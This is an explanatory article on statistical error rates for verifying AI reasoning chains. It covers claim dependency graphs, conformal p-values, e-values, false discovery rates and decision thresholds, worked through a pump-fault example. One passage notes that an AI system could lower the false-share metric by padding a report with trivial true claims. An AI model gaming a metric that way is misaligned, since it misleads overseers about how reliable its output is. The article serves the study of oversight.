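# Choosing the Error Rate for Oversight of Multi-Step AI Reasoning

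## How AI reasoning is split into claims and checked

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They do this mainly because it improves their answers, but a person or a second model can also check the reasoning for mistakes. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) describe such checking as one layer of AI oversight, whose value depends on how far it can be relied on. Every checker misses some mistakes, so anyone who relies on one has to decide first whether to count misses per statement, per finished piece of reasoning, or as a share of everything the checker let through, and then how many to tolerate.

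### Claims and the graph that joins them

Suppose a water utility asks an AI system why a pump stopped overnight and what to do about it. The system's report contains eight statements.

| Claim | Statement | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Pressure fell at 02:10 | plant records |
| C2 | Valve A closed at 02:05 | plant records |
| C3 | The tank sensor reads correctly | plant records |
| C4 | The valve caused the fall | C1, C2 |
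| C5 | The tank is below its safe level | C3 |
| C6 | Reopen valve A | C4 |
| C7 | Refill the tank | C5 |
| C8 | Restart the pump at 06:00 | C6, C7 |

Each row is a claim, or step, which is one statement that a reader can judge to be true and supported, or not. For a recommendation such as C6, the reader judges whether it is the right thing to do given C4. The eight claims, including the conclusion, make up the output. Drawing an arrow from each premise to the claims that depend on it turns the list into a dependency graph. The graph has no cycles because no claim may depend on itself, either directly or through other claims. Its valve branch (C1, C2, C4, C6) and tank branch (C3, C5, C7) meet only at C8.

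There is no single right way to divide a text into claims. *DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) treats a step of mathematical reasoning as a conclusion, which forms a node of a graph, plus the justification that leads to it, which forms an edge, but acknowledges that this division is not unique. If C1 and C2 were merged into one sentence, the pump report would have seven claims with the same content, so any error count per claim depends on how the text is divided. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 mathematical solutions with expert labels. Some models had split their solutions into short fragments and others had written long paragraphs, so the researchers had another model divide every solution into steps of a consistent size before anyone labelled it.

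The links between steps must also be identified, since models rarely state which earlier steps a step uses. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) define a step's premises as the smallest set of earlier steps from which a checker can verify it, so that removing any premise makes the step unverifiable. They then asked language models to identify these premises. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o found 94% of the true premises, and 86% of the premises it proposed were correct. On competition problems, the figures were 90% and 69%.

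A missing link does more harm than an extra one. If the arrow from C3 to C5 is missing, the whole tank branch still looks sound when the sensor is broken, whereas an extra arrow only casts undeserved suspicion on a claim. Recovering the graph seems worth the effort. In the same experiments, checking each step against only its premises, instead of all the preceding text, raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points.

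### Three ways for a claim to be wrong

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which presents a checking method named ARES, divides errors into three kinds and illustrates them with a short piece of algebra. The problem states that x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. A model copies the fraction as 3/5, and this step is *ungrounded* because it misstates the given facts. From 3/5 the model derives 5x = 9x − 20, where correct algebra gives 9x − 21, so this step is *invalid* because it does not follow from its premises. The model then correctly solves 5x = 9x − 20 to get x = 5. This answer is wrong even though the step is valid, and the error is called *propagated* because it comes from a false premise.

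All three types of error can occur in the pump example. If the valve log shows 02:15 instead of 02:05, C2 is ungrounded. If both times are right but a power dip at 02:09 explains the pressure, C4 is invalid, since one event preceding another does not prove that it caused the other. If the tank sensor is stuck, C5 and C7 are propagated errors, each a reasonable inference from the line before it.

Researchers disagree about how to label propagated errors. Zheng and colleagues mark only the earliest error in each solution, because whether later steps are correct becomes debatable once they build on a wrong value. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) labels stretches of text from the beginning, so everything after the first error counts as wrong. This works poorly for a branching output, where a false C2 would make C3 and C5 count as wrong even though they don't depend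 on it. Mukherjee and colleagues instead use the graph, and mark a locally correct step as an "accumulation error" only if one of its own premises is wrong. This report follows their usage and counts a claim that rests on a false premise as unsupported, even if the claim happens to be true. For example, a reading from a stuck sensor gives no reason to think the tank needs refilling, even if it does.

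In *From Anomalies to Failures*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied failed runs of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They write that these failures often come from errors that spread and grow along the run rather than from isolated slips. Their labelling scheme therefore classes each error as a root error, an error propagated from an earlier one, or an error that amplifies one already present. AI systems did all of the labelling for the 100 runs in the final set by drafting, reviewing and cross-examining one another's work, and their labels agreed closely with a reference set curated by human experts.

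A correct conclusion is weak evidence that the claims behind it are sound. Among solutions that reached the right answer, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, their hardest set. The graph helps to show how much such a step matters. Yeadon and colleagues collected physics solutions from three frontier models. Of the 154 with correct answers, 24 contained a false step, but the argument for the answer itself failed in only two of those. In the other 22, the false step was in a side remark, in an approach the model later dropped or repaired, or in a calculation whose error did not change the answer.

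### How ARES scores a claim

ARES is designed to keep an early error from affecting the check of later claims. It uses an entailment model, which estimates the probability that a set of premises entails a claim. The premise set starts with the base claims, which are the facts given at the outset (for the pump, the plant's records). ARES computes the first derived claim's entailment probability, then adds the claim to the premise set with that probability and otherwise discards it. It does the same for each later claim, using only the premises then in the set. It repeats this process many times, and a claim's score is its average entailment probability across the passes.

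Suppose the entailment model gives C3 a probability of 0.7, and gives C5 a probability of 0.95 if C3 is among the premises and 0.05 if it is not. The score of C5 is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. A checker that treated every earlier sentence as true would have given C5 a score of 0.95.

For m derived claims, the method guarantees that at least ln(2m/δ)/(2ε²) passes bring every estimated score within ε of its exact value, with probability at least 1 − δ. Ten claims with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1 require 265 passes. The guarantee covers only sampling error and doesn't limit how often a false claim gets through, because the exact value is the one the entailment model implies. If that model wrongly treats a valve closing as always explaining a pressure drop, more passes only bring the estimate closer to the wrong score.

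On synthetic proofs built to contain propagated errors, ARES with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model reached an F1 score of 0.90, against 0.63 for the next best method. F1 combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that were justified, and a perfect score is 1. On PRMBench, a set of mathematical reasoning chains, ARES scored 0.640, while prompting the same model to judge the whole chain scored 0.643. You et al. explain that error propagation is limited in natural datasets and that annotators do not always mark it. ARES therefore seems valuable for reasoning with long chains of dependent steps, but seems to make little difference elsewhere.

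### Where the first error falls

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first labelled error often came after several correct steps in six datasets of reasoning traces (a trace is the full written working for one problem). Other counts seem less encouraging. In ProcessBench, many first errors fall within the first four steps on the two easier sets of problems, and between the second and sixth steps on the two harder ones. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a set of traces about sound recordings, first errors cluster around steps 2 and 3.

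These findings conflict less than they seem to. The erroneous solutions in ProcessBench average five to nine steps, so an error at step four is early even though three correct steps come before it. An error's position in the list also overstates how much damage it does. In the pump report, five claims come after C3, but only three (C5, C7 and C8) depend on it.

### Scores, thresholds and past cases

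A verifier scores each claim by how likely it is to be wrong. It can be a person, a program, a language model with a suitable prompt, or a process reward model, which is a language model trained to grade reasoning step by step. Claims that score at or below a threshold are accepted as established, and the rest are flagged for review or dropped. Accepting a false or unsupported claim is called a false acceptance, and flagging a sound one is called a false alarm.

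Verifiers differ widely in how many faulty traces they catch and how many clean ones they wrongly flag. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models 237 physics traces without the reference answers and asked whether each trace contained an error. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the eight, flagged 73% of the faulty traces and 4% of the clean ones. Deepseek-v4flash flagged 97% of the faulty traces but also 92% of the clean ones. Naming the exact step that contained the error was harder, and the eight models did so for an average of 26% of the faulty traces.

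A raw score of 0.12 therefore means little without a calibration set, a collection of past cases with labels showing which claims were wrong. Conformal methods use this set to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee holds even when the verifier is poor, but the threshold is then stricter, so fewer claims pass.

It depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the new case in among the calibration cases would not change their joint distribution, so their order does not reveal which case is new. Cheung and colleagues apply this assumption to whole traces, so the steps within a trace can depend on one another in any way. The assumption holds if past and future cases come from the same mix of tasks, the same model and prompt, and the same labelling rules. The verifier must also be fixed beforehand, and the cases used to train it cannot be reused for calibration.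 A year of reports on similar pumps might qualify, but the utility would need new calibration cases if it switched to a new model.

The labels are less reliable than the mathematics that uses them. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of human annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error and 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. Any guarantee from calibration applies only to errors as the annotators marked them, so if they tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, the stated rate will tend not to include it.

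### Accepting a claim as a statistical test

Checking a claim in a chain of reasoning can be treated as a statistical hypothesis test. Such a test starts from a null hypothesis and rejects it when the data would be surprising if it were true. Here the null hypothesis is "this claim is false or unsupported", so accepting the claim means rejecting the null. (Statisticians often use "accept" for the opposite outcome, not rejecting the null.) This puts the burden of proof on the claim, and failing the test means only that the claim has not been established, not that it has been refuted.

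The meaning of "unsupported" depends on the labelling rules. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error, but Yeadon and colleagues do not mark a plausible claim false merely because its justification is incomplete. The timing makes C4 plausible, but no argument excludes other causes, so C4 would be an error under the first rule and not necessarily under the second. Calibration sets built under the two rules would therefore test C4 against different nulls.

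A *p-value* is a number that, if the claim is false, falls at or below any level t with probability at most t. A small p-value is thus something a false claim seldom produces. The verifier's score yields one by simple ranking. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, worked out the statistics for spotting unusual data points, and their formula carries over if the reference group consists of n claims known to be false:

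p = (1 + number of known false claims scoring at or below the new claim) / (n + 1)

To test C4, we draw one known false claim from each of 19 past pump reports. The verifier gives C4 a score of 0.12, and only one of the 19 false claims scored that low, so p = (1 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.10. The formula works because, if C4 is false and exchangeable with the other 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it lands in the lowest two with probability 2/20. With only 19 false claims, p cannot fall below 1/20, however low C4 scores. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 known false claims.

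This p-value does not mean that C4 has a 10% chance of being false, because that chance also depends on how common false claims of its sort are. The p-value is also valid only on average over possible calibration sets. A utility has only one set, and if its 19 false claims happen to have unusually high scores, new false claims will look better than they should. Bates and colleagues warn that a large fraction of users with unlucky sets may get systematically invalid results. When two otherwise unrelated false claims are checked against the same 19 reference claims, their p-values have a correlation of 1/21. That is slight, but some standard ways of combining p-values assume no correlation.

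An *e-value* expresses the same evidence on another scale. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define it as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, which here is that the claim is false. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains it as a bet against the null, in which a sceptic pays 1 and receives the e-value. If the null is true, the bet makes no money on average, so a large payoff is evidence against the null.

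Suppose a verifier only passes or flags claims, and is known to pass 10% of false claims and 80% of sound ones. A pass can then be given an e-value of 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a flag 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The expected e-value for a false claim is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (0.2/0.9) = 1, as the definition requires. By Markov's inequality, a false claim reaches an e-value of 20 or more with probability at most 1/20, so a threshold of 20 is roughly equivalent to a p-value threshold of 0.05.

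P-values and e-values can be converted into each other, but conversion loses evidence. *E-variables and tests of randomness for distribution classes* (2026) gives the standard formulas: if e is an e-value, 1/e is a valid p-value, and if p is a p-value, κp^(κ−1) is a valid e-value for any κ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ = 1/2, the p-value of 0.10 for C4 becomes an e-value of about 1.58, which converts back to a p-value of 0.63, so most of the evidence is lost.

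E-values have the advantage of being easy to combine. If three pass-or-flag verifiers check C4 and return 8, 8 and 0.22, the average, about 5.4, is also a valid e-value, even if the verifiers were trained on the same data and share blind spots. This is because the expected value of an average equals the average of the expected values, whether or not the quantities depend on each other. The plain average of three p-values is not guaranteed to be a valid p-value.

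## What is counted: the mistake, the unit and the denominator

A p-value or an e-value measures the evidence for one claim, but the water utility receives whole reports and has to judge a verifier by how well it works across all of them. If a supplier says its verifier has "a 5% error rate", that could mean that the verifier accepts 5% of false claims, that it flags 5% of sound claims, that 5% of accepted claims are false, or that 5% of reports still contain a false claim after checking. A verifier can do well on one of these figures and badly on another, so the utility needs to know which mistake the supplier counted, in what unit, and out of what total.

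### False acceptances and false alarms

*Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026), a textbook on testing many hypotheses at once, uses the standard terms: rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive, and failing to reject a false one is a false negative. Since the null hypothesis here is that the claim is false or unsupported, a false acceptance is a false positive. Engineers who build error detectors often use "false positive" for the opposite mistake, wrongly flagging a claim, because their "positive" is a flag. A "4% false positive rate" can therefore describe either mistake.

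Statisticians tend to guard more carefully against false positives than against false negatives. Hemerik explains that researchers often publish when they reject the null hypothesis and usually have no reason to publish otherwise. A plant operator is in a similar position, because she acts on accepted claims and rechecks flagged ones.

The standard error rates for multiple tests therefore count false acceptances. A verifier that flags every claim scores zero on all of them, so they mean little unless reported with its statistical power, which here is the expected share of an output's sound claims that the verifier accepts.

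### The formulas

For one output, let R be the number of claims the verifier accepts, and V the number of those that are false or unsupported. If the tank sensor is stuck, four of the pump report's eight claims are bad (C3, C5, C7 and C8). A verifier that flags only C8 accepts the other seven, three of which are bad, so R = 7 and V = 3. If an annotator marked only the earliest error, V would be 1, so the labelling rule affects every rate in the table.

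| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Per-claim error rate | P(accept the claim), for a false claim | Chance that a given false claim gets through |
| Expected number of false acceptances | E[V] | Average number of false acceptances per output |
| Per-output error rate | P(V ≥ 1) | Chance that an output's accepted part contains at least one false claim |
| False discovery proportion (FDP) | V/R, or 0 if R = 0 | Share of accepted claims that are false in one output |
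| False discovery rate (FDR) | E[FDP] | Average of that share over outputs |
| Exceedance guarantee | P(FDP > g) ≤ a | Limit on how often the share passes g |

In the pump report, the FDP is 3/7, or about 43%. Statisticians call the per-output error rate the familywise error rate, where the "family" is the set of hypotheses they test together. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the FDR as a less strict alternative. Lehmann and Romano (2005), in *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, later developed methods for bounding P(FDP > g) and P(V ≥ k). The second bound tolerates up to k − 1 false acceptances.

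An exceedance guarantee limits how often the proportion of accepted claims that are false can exceed a set limit. With a limit of g = 10% and a probability of a = 5%, for example, at most 5% of outputs may have more than a tenth of their accepted claims false. *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Controlling the False Discovery Exceedance* (2021) recommends this kind of guarantee over the FDR when the FDP varies a lot from case to case.

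### From one claim to a whole output

Expected values add even when the claims depend on one another. If an output contains m₀ false claims and the verifier accepts each with probability at most t, then the expected number of false acceptances, E[V], is at most m₀t. The per-output error rate, P(V ≥ 1), can't be higher than E[V], because V is at least 1 in every output that has a false acceptance. The same reasoning gives P(V ≥ k) ≤ E[V]/k.

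Suppose an output has 50 claims, each with a 1% chance of being both false and accepted. This could happen if a tenth of claims were false and the verifier accepted a tenth of those. The expected number of accepted false claims, E[V], is then 0.5. If the mistakes are independent, the probability that an output contains none is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so 39.5% of outputs contain at least one. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) applies the same formula to AI systems that test scientific hypotheses. With a 5% chance of a false positive in each test, the chance of at least one exceeds 64% for 20 independent tests and 99% for 100.

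Nobody can calculate the per-output rate from the 1% figure without knowing how often the mistakes occur together. If the 50 possible mistakes always occurred together, only 1% of outputs would contain any, and if no two ever did, 50% would. Mistakes in a chain of reasoning probably occur together more often than mistakes in independent claims, since one stuck sensor makes three further claims unsupported.

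### How the rates bound one another

The FDR is never higher than the per-output error rate. To see why, let I equal 1 if an output has at least one false acceptance and 0 if it has none. When V = 0, the FDP and I are both 0. When V ≥ 1, I is 1 and the FDP is at most 1. So FDP ≤ I in every output, and averaging both sides gives

FDR = E[FDP] ≤ E[I] = P(V ≥ 1).

*Most Powerful Test with Exact Family-Wise Error Rate Control* (2025) proves the result by considering the same two cases. So any method that keeps the per-output rate below 5% also keeps the FDR below 5%, but the reverse doesn't hold.

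If every claim in the output is false, the two rates are equal, as Benjamini and Hochberg point out in the summary of their paper. Every acceptance is then a false acceptance, so V = R, and the FDP is 1 whenever the verifier accepts anything. An FDR bound therefore still offers some protection against a worthless output. If a method keeps the FDR at or below 5% whichever claims are false, it accepts something from an output with no sound claims at most 5% of the time.

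An FDR bound also limits how often the FDP can be large. Whenever the FDP exceeds g, it contributes more than g to the average, so the average is at least g times the probability of that happening. Rearranged, this gives

P(FDP > g) ≤ FDR/g.

This is again Markov's inequality, which gives a weak bound. With an FDR of 5%, it allows the FDP to exceed 10% in up to half of all outputs and 50% in up to a tenth. Lehmann and Romano call it very crude for this reason, and note that controlling the FDR does not stop the FDP from varying.

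Conversely, an exceedance guarantee implies a bound on the FDR. Outputs within the limit have an FDP of at most g, and the rest have an FDP of at most 1, so FDR ≤ g + a(1 − g). With g = 10% and a = 5%, the FDR is at most 14.5%, so a utility that wants an average below 10% would need to check the average separately.

*Resampling-based multi-resolution false discovery exceedance control* (2025) notes that an exceedance guarantee with a limit of g = 0 is the same as a bound on the per-output error rate, because the FDP is above zero exactly when V ≥ 1. For short outputs, the two are also equivalent at limits well above zero. If the verifier accepts ten claims, the smallest possible FDP other than zero is 10%, so even one false claim exceeds a limit of 5%. Hemerik found something similar with 31 tests on house prices, where a method with a 10% exceedance limit rejected ten hypotheses, as did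 methods that control the familywise error rate. Exceedance guarantees seem likely to offer an advantage over per-output bounds only for long reports, or for claims pooled from many reports.

### The same hundred mistakes, spread out or packed together

These inequalities allow the rates to differ widely. Suppose the utility checks 1,000 outputs, the verifier accepts ten claims in each, and 100 of the 10,000 accepted claims are false. There could be one false claim in each of 100 outputs, or ten in each of ten outputs.

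| | One in each of 100 outputs | Ten in each of 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average false acceptances per output | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| FDR | 1% | 1% |
| Per-output error rate | 10% | 1% |
| Outputs with an FDP above 20% | 0% | 1% |

The FDR is 1% in both columns, because the average FDP is 100 × 10% ÷ 1,000 when the mistakes are spread out and 10 × 100% ÷ 1,000 when they are packed together. The per-output error rate is ten times higher in the spread-out case. A 20% exceedance limit reverses the ranking, because no output breaches it in the spread-out case, while ten entirely wrong outputs breach it in the packed case. Which case the utility should prefer depends on what it does with a report with one bad claim.

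The table doesn't give a per-claim error rate because the numbers so far don't determine one. If the AI system wrote 200 false claims and the verifier accepted 100 of them, the rate is 50%. If it wrote 10,000 and the verifier accepted the same number, the rate is 1%.

A bound on the error rate for one unit doesn't carry over to a larger unit. In the spread-out case, a manager who reads that 1% of accepted claims are false might conclude that 1% of reports are flawed, when 10% are. *Testing hypotheses on a tree* (Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in genetics. Researchers test millions of links between individual DNA variants and genes, then report the genes that have at least one link. An FDR guarantee for the links doesn't cover the list of genes, because the FDR depends on what counts as a discovery. For the pump report, the utility could count every claim,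 only the recommendations (C6, C7 and C8), or only the final one, and each choice would give a different FDR.

Counting every claim also lets an AI system lower the rate by padding its report. If one of ten accepted claims is false, the FDP is 10%. If the system adds ten obvious truths, such as the date and the name of the plant, and the verifier accepts them, the FDP falls to 5%, although the report is no safer. The per-output error rate stays the same because the report still contains the false claim.

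The FDR gives every output equal weight, even when the verifier accepts many more claims from a longer output. Suppose the verifier accepts two claims from one report, one of them false, and 98 claims from another, all sound. The average FDP is 25%, but only 1% of the 100 accepted claims are false. A supplier could honestly describe either number as the share of accepted claims that are false.

### Out of which total?

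Suppose a check accepts or stops each output as a whole, and that it accepts 10% of flawed outputs and stops 10% of sound ones. How far the utility can trust an accepted output then depends on the base rate, which is the share of outputs that were flawed before the check.

| Out of 1,000 outputs | 30% flawed at the start | 80% flawed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs accepted | 30 of 300 | 80 of 800 |
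| Sound outputs accepted | 630 of 700 | 180 of 200 |
| Flawed share of all outputs, after the check | 3% | 8% |
| Flawed share of accepted outputs | 30 of 660, about 4.5% | 80 of 260, about 31% |
| Sound share of stopped outputs | 70 of 340, about 21% | 20 of 740, about 3% |

The check is equally good in both columns. Its error rate, counting missed flaws, is 10% of flawed outputs, 3% or 8% of all outputs, and 4.5% or 31% of accepted outputs. In the right-hand column, nearly every alarm is justified, but almost a third of accepted outputs are flawed. A test on easy tasks, where few outputs are flawed, would therefore underestimate the share of accepted outputs that are flawed on hard tasks.

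The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the number of flawed outputs for each sound one:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of flawed outputs accepted ÷ share of sound outputs accepted).

If 80% of outputs are flawed, the odds that an output is flawed are 4 to 1 before the check. The check accepts 10% of flawed outputs and 90% of sound ones, so acceptance multiplies those odds by 10% ÷ 90%, or 1/9. The odds become 4 to 9, which means 4 in every 13 accepted outputs are flawed.

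Both kinds of mistake enter this ratio, so a verifier that misses few errors can still leave a worse set of accepted outputs. In the physics test by Yeadon and colleagues, Fable 5 accepted 27% of faulty traces and 96% of sound ones, a ratio of 0.28. Deepseek-v4flash accepted only 3% of faulty traces, a ninth of Fable 5's rate, but it also accepted only 8% of sound ones, so its ratio was higher, at about 0.38. If half of all traces were faulty, about 22% of those accepted by Fable 5 would be faulty, against 27% for Deepseek-v4flash. This ranking is not secure, because Deepseek-v4flash accepted very few traces.

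As with outputs, a low per-claim error rate can still leave a high FDR if most claims are false or the verifier accepts few of the sound ones. Sargsyan simulated a research system that tested 2,000 hypotheses, each at a fixed 5% threshold, and 41% of its discoveries were false.

### A guarantee on answering and being wrong

*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which the choice of denominator makes a large difference. The unit is a question with one final answer. A language model writes 16 separate chains of thought for each question, and a second model (or another quality score) weights each chain. The system adds up the weights for each answer and uses the leading answer's share of the total weight as its confidence. It gives that answer if the share is above a threshold and otherwise abstains.

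The threshold comes from 200 calibration questions with known answers. For a target of 10%, the method takes the lowest threshold at which the system gives a wrong answer to at most 19 of the 200. The limit is 19 instead of 20 because the system might also get the new question wrong, which would make 20 errors in 201 questions, just under 10%. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the probability that the system answers it and is wrong is at most 10%.

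Gu and colleagues call this probability the confident-error rate, and its total is all questions, including those the system declines. Someone who receives an answer would probably rather know how often the answers given are wrong. The paper gives the link between the two:

error rate among answers = confident-error rate ÷ share of questions answered.

In each of these three experiments with small open-weight models, the system met the 10% target on average over 20 random splits of the data into calibration and test questions.

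| Questions and model | Share answered | Wrong answers, out of all questions | Wrong answers, out of those given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), R1-Qwen-1.5B | 95% | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| Hard competition mathematics (MATH-Hard), Qwen3-8B | 55% | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Questions that combine several passages (HotpotQA), Qwen3-1.7B | 27% | 9.1% | 33.2% |

On HotpotQA, about a third of the system's answers were wrong, although the guarantee held. Tightening the target to 5% lowered the confident-error rate to 4.8%, but the system then answered only 15% of questions, and 32% of those answers were still wrong. On MATH-Hard, the same change lowered the error rate among answers from 16.8% to 9.8%.

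The difference comes from how well the confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones. Gu and colleagues prove that abstaining raises the accuracy of the remaining answers only if correct answers pass the threshold more often than wrong ones do. On HotpotQA the gap between those two pass rates was small, so a stricter threshold removed correct and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. The guarantee holds without any gap, and even a system that never answered would satisfy it.

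The confident-error rate is still a reasonable target. Gu and colleagues choose it for settings where a person or a fallback system can handle the unanswered questions, and they report accuracy among answers separately. But a buyer would be wrong to read "at most 10% confident errors" as "at least 90% of answers are right", and would be furthest off on hard questions.

The FDR has the same feature, because outputs from which the verifier accepts nothing count as zeros in the average. The average FDP among outputs with at least one accepted claim is FDR ÷ P(R ≥ 1). If the FDR is 5% and the verifier accepts something in only a fifth of outputs, the average FDP in those outputs is 25%. Hemerik gives a similar warning about the familywise error rate. If 1,000 outputs contain no sound claims and the per-output error rate is 5%, the verifier accepts something from about 50 of them, and all 50 contain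 a false acceptance.

### On average or with high probability

A stated error rate can also be an average that hides differences between kinds of task. Statisticians normally require a stronger guarantee. For example, *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (Goeman, de Heide and Solari, 2025) defines FDR control as a bound that holds under every probability distribution the statistical model allows, and so for every possible combination of true and false hypotheses. A rate calibrated on past cases usually holds only on average over the mix of tasks those cases came from. Suppose four fifths of the utility's reports concern routine faults and have a per-output error rate of 1%, while the rest concern unusual faults and have a rate of 21%. The overall rate is 5%, but an engineer who reads only the reports on unusual faults sees an error rate about four times as high.

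The second average is over calibration sets. As with conformal p-values, Gu and colleagues' guarantee does not hold for each particular set. In the HotpotQA experiment, the confident-error rate had a mean of 9.1% over the 20 divisions and a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. With about 1,100 test questions each time, chance variation in the test set would account for less than one point of that spread, so most of it must come from the calibration sets. A calibration set one standard deviation worse than average would give a rate of about 11.5%, above the 10% target.

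If the utility needs the rate to hold for its own calibration set, it should ask for a two-part guarantee, such as an error rate of at most 10% with 95% probability over the draw of the calibration set. This requires a stricter threshold or more labelled cases.

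## Deriving the error rate from the harm of acting

The utility could ask for a guarantee on any of these rates, and which one it needs depends on what its staff do with a report. A false claim does more harm when an engineer restarts a pump because of it than when the engineer treats the report as a list of things to investigate. Once the utility writes down how much harm a false claim would do in each case, the choice of rate mostly follows.

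### Three ways to write the loss

A loss function assigns each possible outcome a number for how bad it is. In the table, c is a loss in pounds or any other unit. As before, R is the number of accepted claims in one output, and V is the number of those that are false.

| What a mistake costs | Loss for one output | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount if any accepted claim is false | c if V ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | c × per-output error rate |
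| An amount for each false claim | c × V | c × expected number of false acceptances |
| An amount proportional to the false share | c × V/R, or 0 if R = 0 | c × FDR |

Each entry in the last column is the average of the loss in the middle column. For example, a loss that equals c when V ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise has an average of c × P(V ≥ 1). A limit on the expected loss therefore sets a limit on the error rate. If a flawed plan costs £10,000 and the utility can bear an expected loss of £500 per plan, the per-output error rate must be at most 5%. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) defines error rates generally as expected losses that a testing method keeps below a chosen level. This definition also covers exceedance guarantees, for which the loss is a fixed amount that applies only when the false share passes the limit.

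Treating the harm as fixed, however many errors there are, suits a plan that someone carries out as a whole. Suppose an AI system writes a 12-step procedure for flushing a water main, and a control program runs it from start to finish. One wrong valve number floods a street, and a second adds little to the damage.

When repairs are separate, each false claim should be assigned its own cost. Suppose a report lists 30 fittings to replace in different buildings, and each needless replacement wastes £200. The expected waste is £200 × E[V], where V is the number of false claims. If each fitting has a 2% chance of error, that comes to £120. Because the total is a sum with one term per fitting, the crew can decide on each fitting separately, however long the list is.

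The false share matters when someone will recheck a limited number of leads. An engineer who has time for five checks and picks leads at random from a longer list of accepted ones will spend an average of 5 × V/R checks on false leads. The FDR is the right rate here because her time is fixed. If she followed up every lead, the wasted time would grow with V, and the loss would again be per false claim.

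### When an action is worth its risk

Suppose an action brings a benefit b if the reasoning behind it is right and costs c if it is wrong, both compared with doing nothing. If q is the probability that the reasoning is wrong, the expected gain is (1 − q)b − qc. The action is worth taking if this is at least zero, which means

q ≤ b/(b + c).

If the harm from a mistake is nine times the benefit of a correct action, the limit is 1/(1 + 9) = 10%. A 5% limit corresponds to harm of 19 times the benefit, and a 1% limit to 99 times. The benefit, b, includes any harm from waiting that acting would prevent. For example, if the tank will run dry by morning, refilling it prevents that harm, so b is larger and the utility can accept more risk.

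A test at the 5% level does not keep q at or below 5%, for the same reason that a p-value is not the probability that a claim is false. It therefore implies a different weighting of the harms from each kind of error. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2021) cites a result by the economist Aleksey Tetenov about decision-makers who minimise their worst-case regret, meaning the gap between what they get and the best they could have had. Testing at the 5% level makes sense for them only if they weight regret from false positives 102 times as heavily as regret from false negatives. At the 1% level, the figure is 970.

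To turn a limit on q into a limit on false acceptances, the utility also needs the base rate. In odds, the acting rule says that the odds of error after acceptance must be at most b/c. Combining this with the earlier formula for odds after acceptance gives

share of flawed conclusions accepted ≤ share of sound ones accepted × (b/c) × (number sound ÷ number flawed before the check).

Suppose the harm of acting on a flawed conclusion is nine times the benefit of acting on a sound one, and the verifier accepts 90% of sound conclusions. If 20% of conclusions are flawed before the check, the verifier can accept up to 40% of the flawed ones, but only 2.5% if 80% are flawed. So the same harm and benefit can require a verifier 16 times stricter on hard tasks, where more conclusions are flawed.

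### The supporting set of a conclusion

An action can go wrong if any claim it rests on is false. The *supporting set* of a conclusion is the conclusion itself plus every claim with a path of arrows to it in the dependency graph. The supporting set for refilling the tank (C7) is C3, C5 and C7, and the one for restarting the pump (C8) is all eight claims.

Suppose each accepted claim has a 2% chance of containing an error of its own, independently of the others, and that any false claim in the supporting set makes the action wrong. The chance that a set of n claims is sound is then 0.98ⁿ. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*, use the same calculation for questions that a model must answer in several steps, multiplying each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. So the calculation doesn't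 need full independence, only that the 2% figure holds whenever the earlier claims are right.

| Action | Supporting set | Risk of error | Expected gain with b = 1, c = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refill the tank (C7) | C3, C5, C7 | 5.9% | +0.41 |
| Reopen valve A (C6) | C1, C2, C4, C6 | 7.8% | +0.22 |
| Restart the pump (C8) | All eight claims | 14.9% | −0.49 |

With a limit of 10%, the utility should refill the tank and reopen the valve but not restart the pump, even though every claim is equally reliable. Restarting would become worthwhile if the chance that each claim is false fell from 2% to 1.3%, or if a mistaken restart did less than 5.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If the utility knows only that each claim is false 2% of the time, and not how the errors are correlated, the risk that a restart is mistaken could be anywhere from 2% to 16%.

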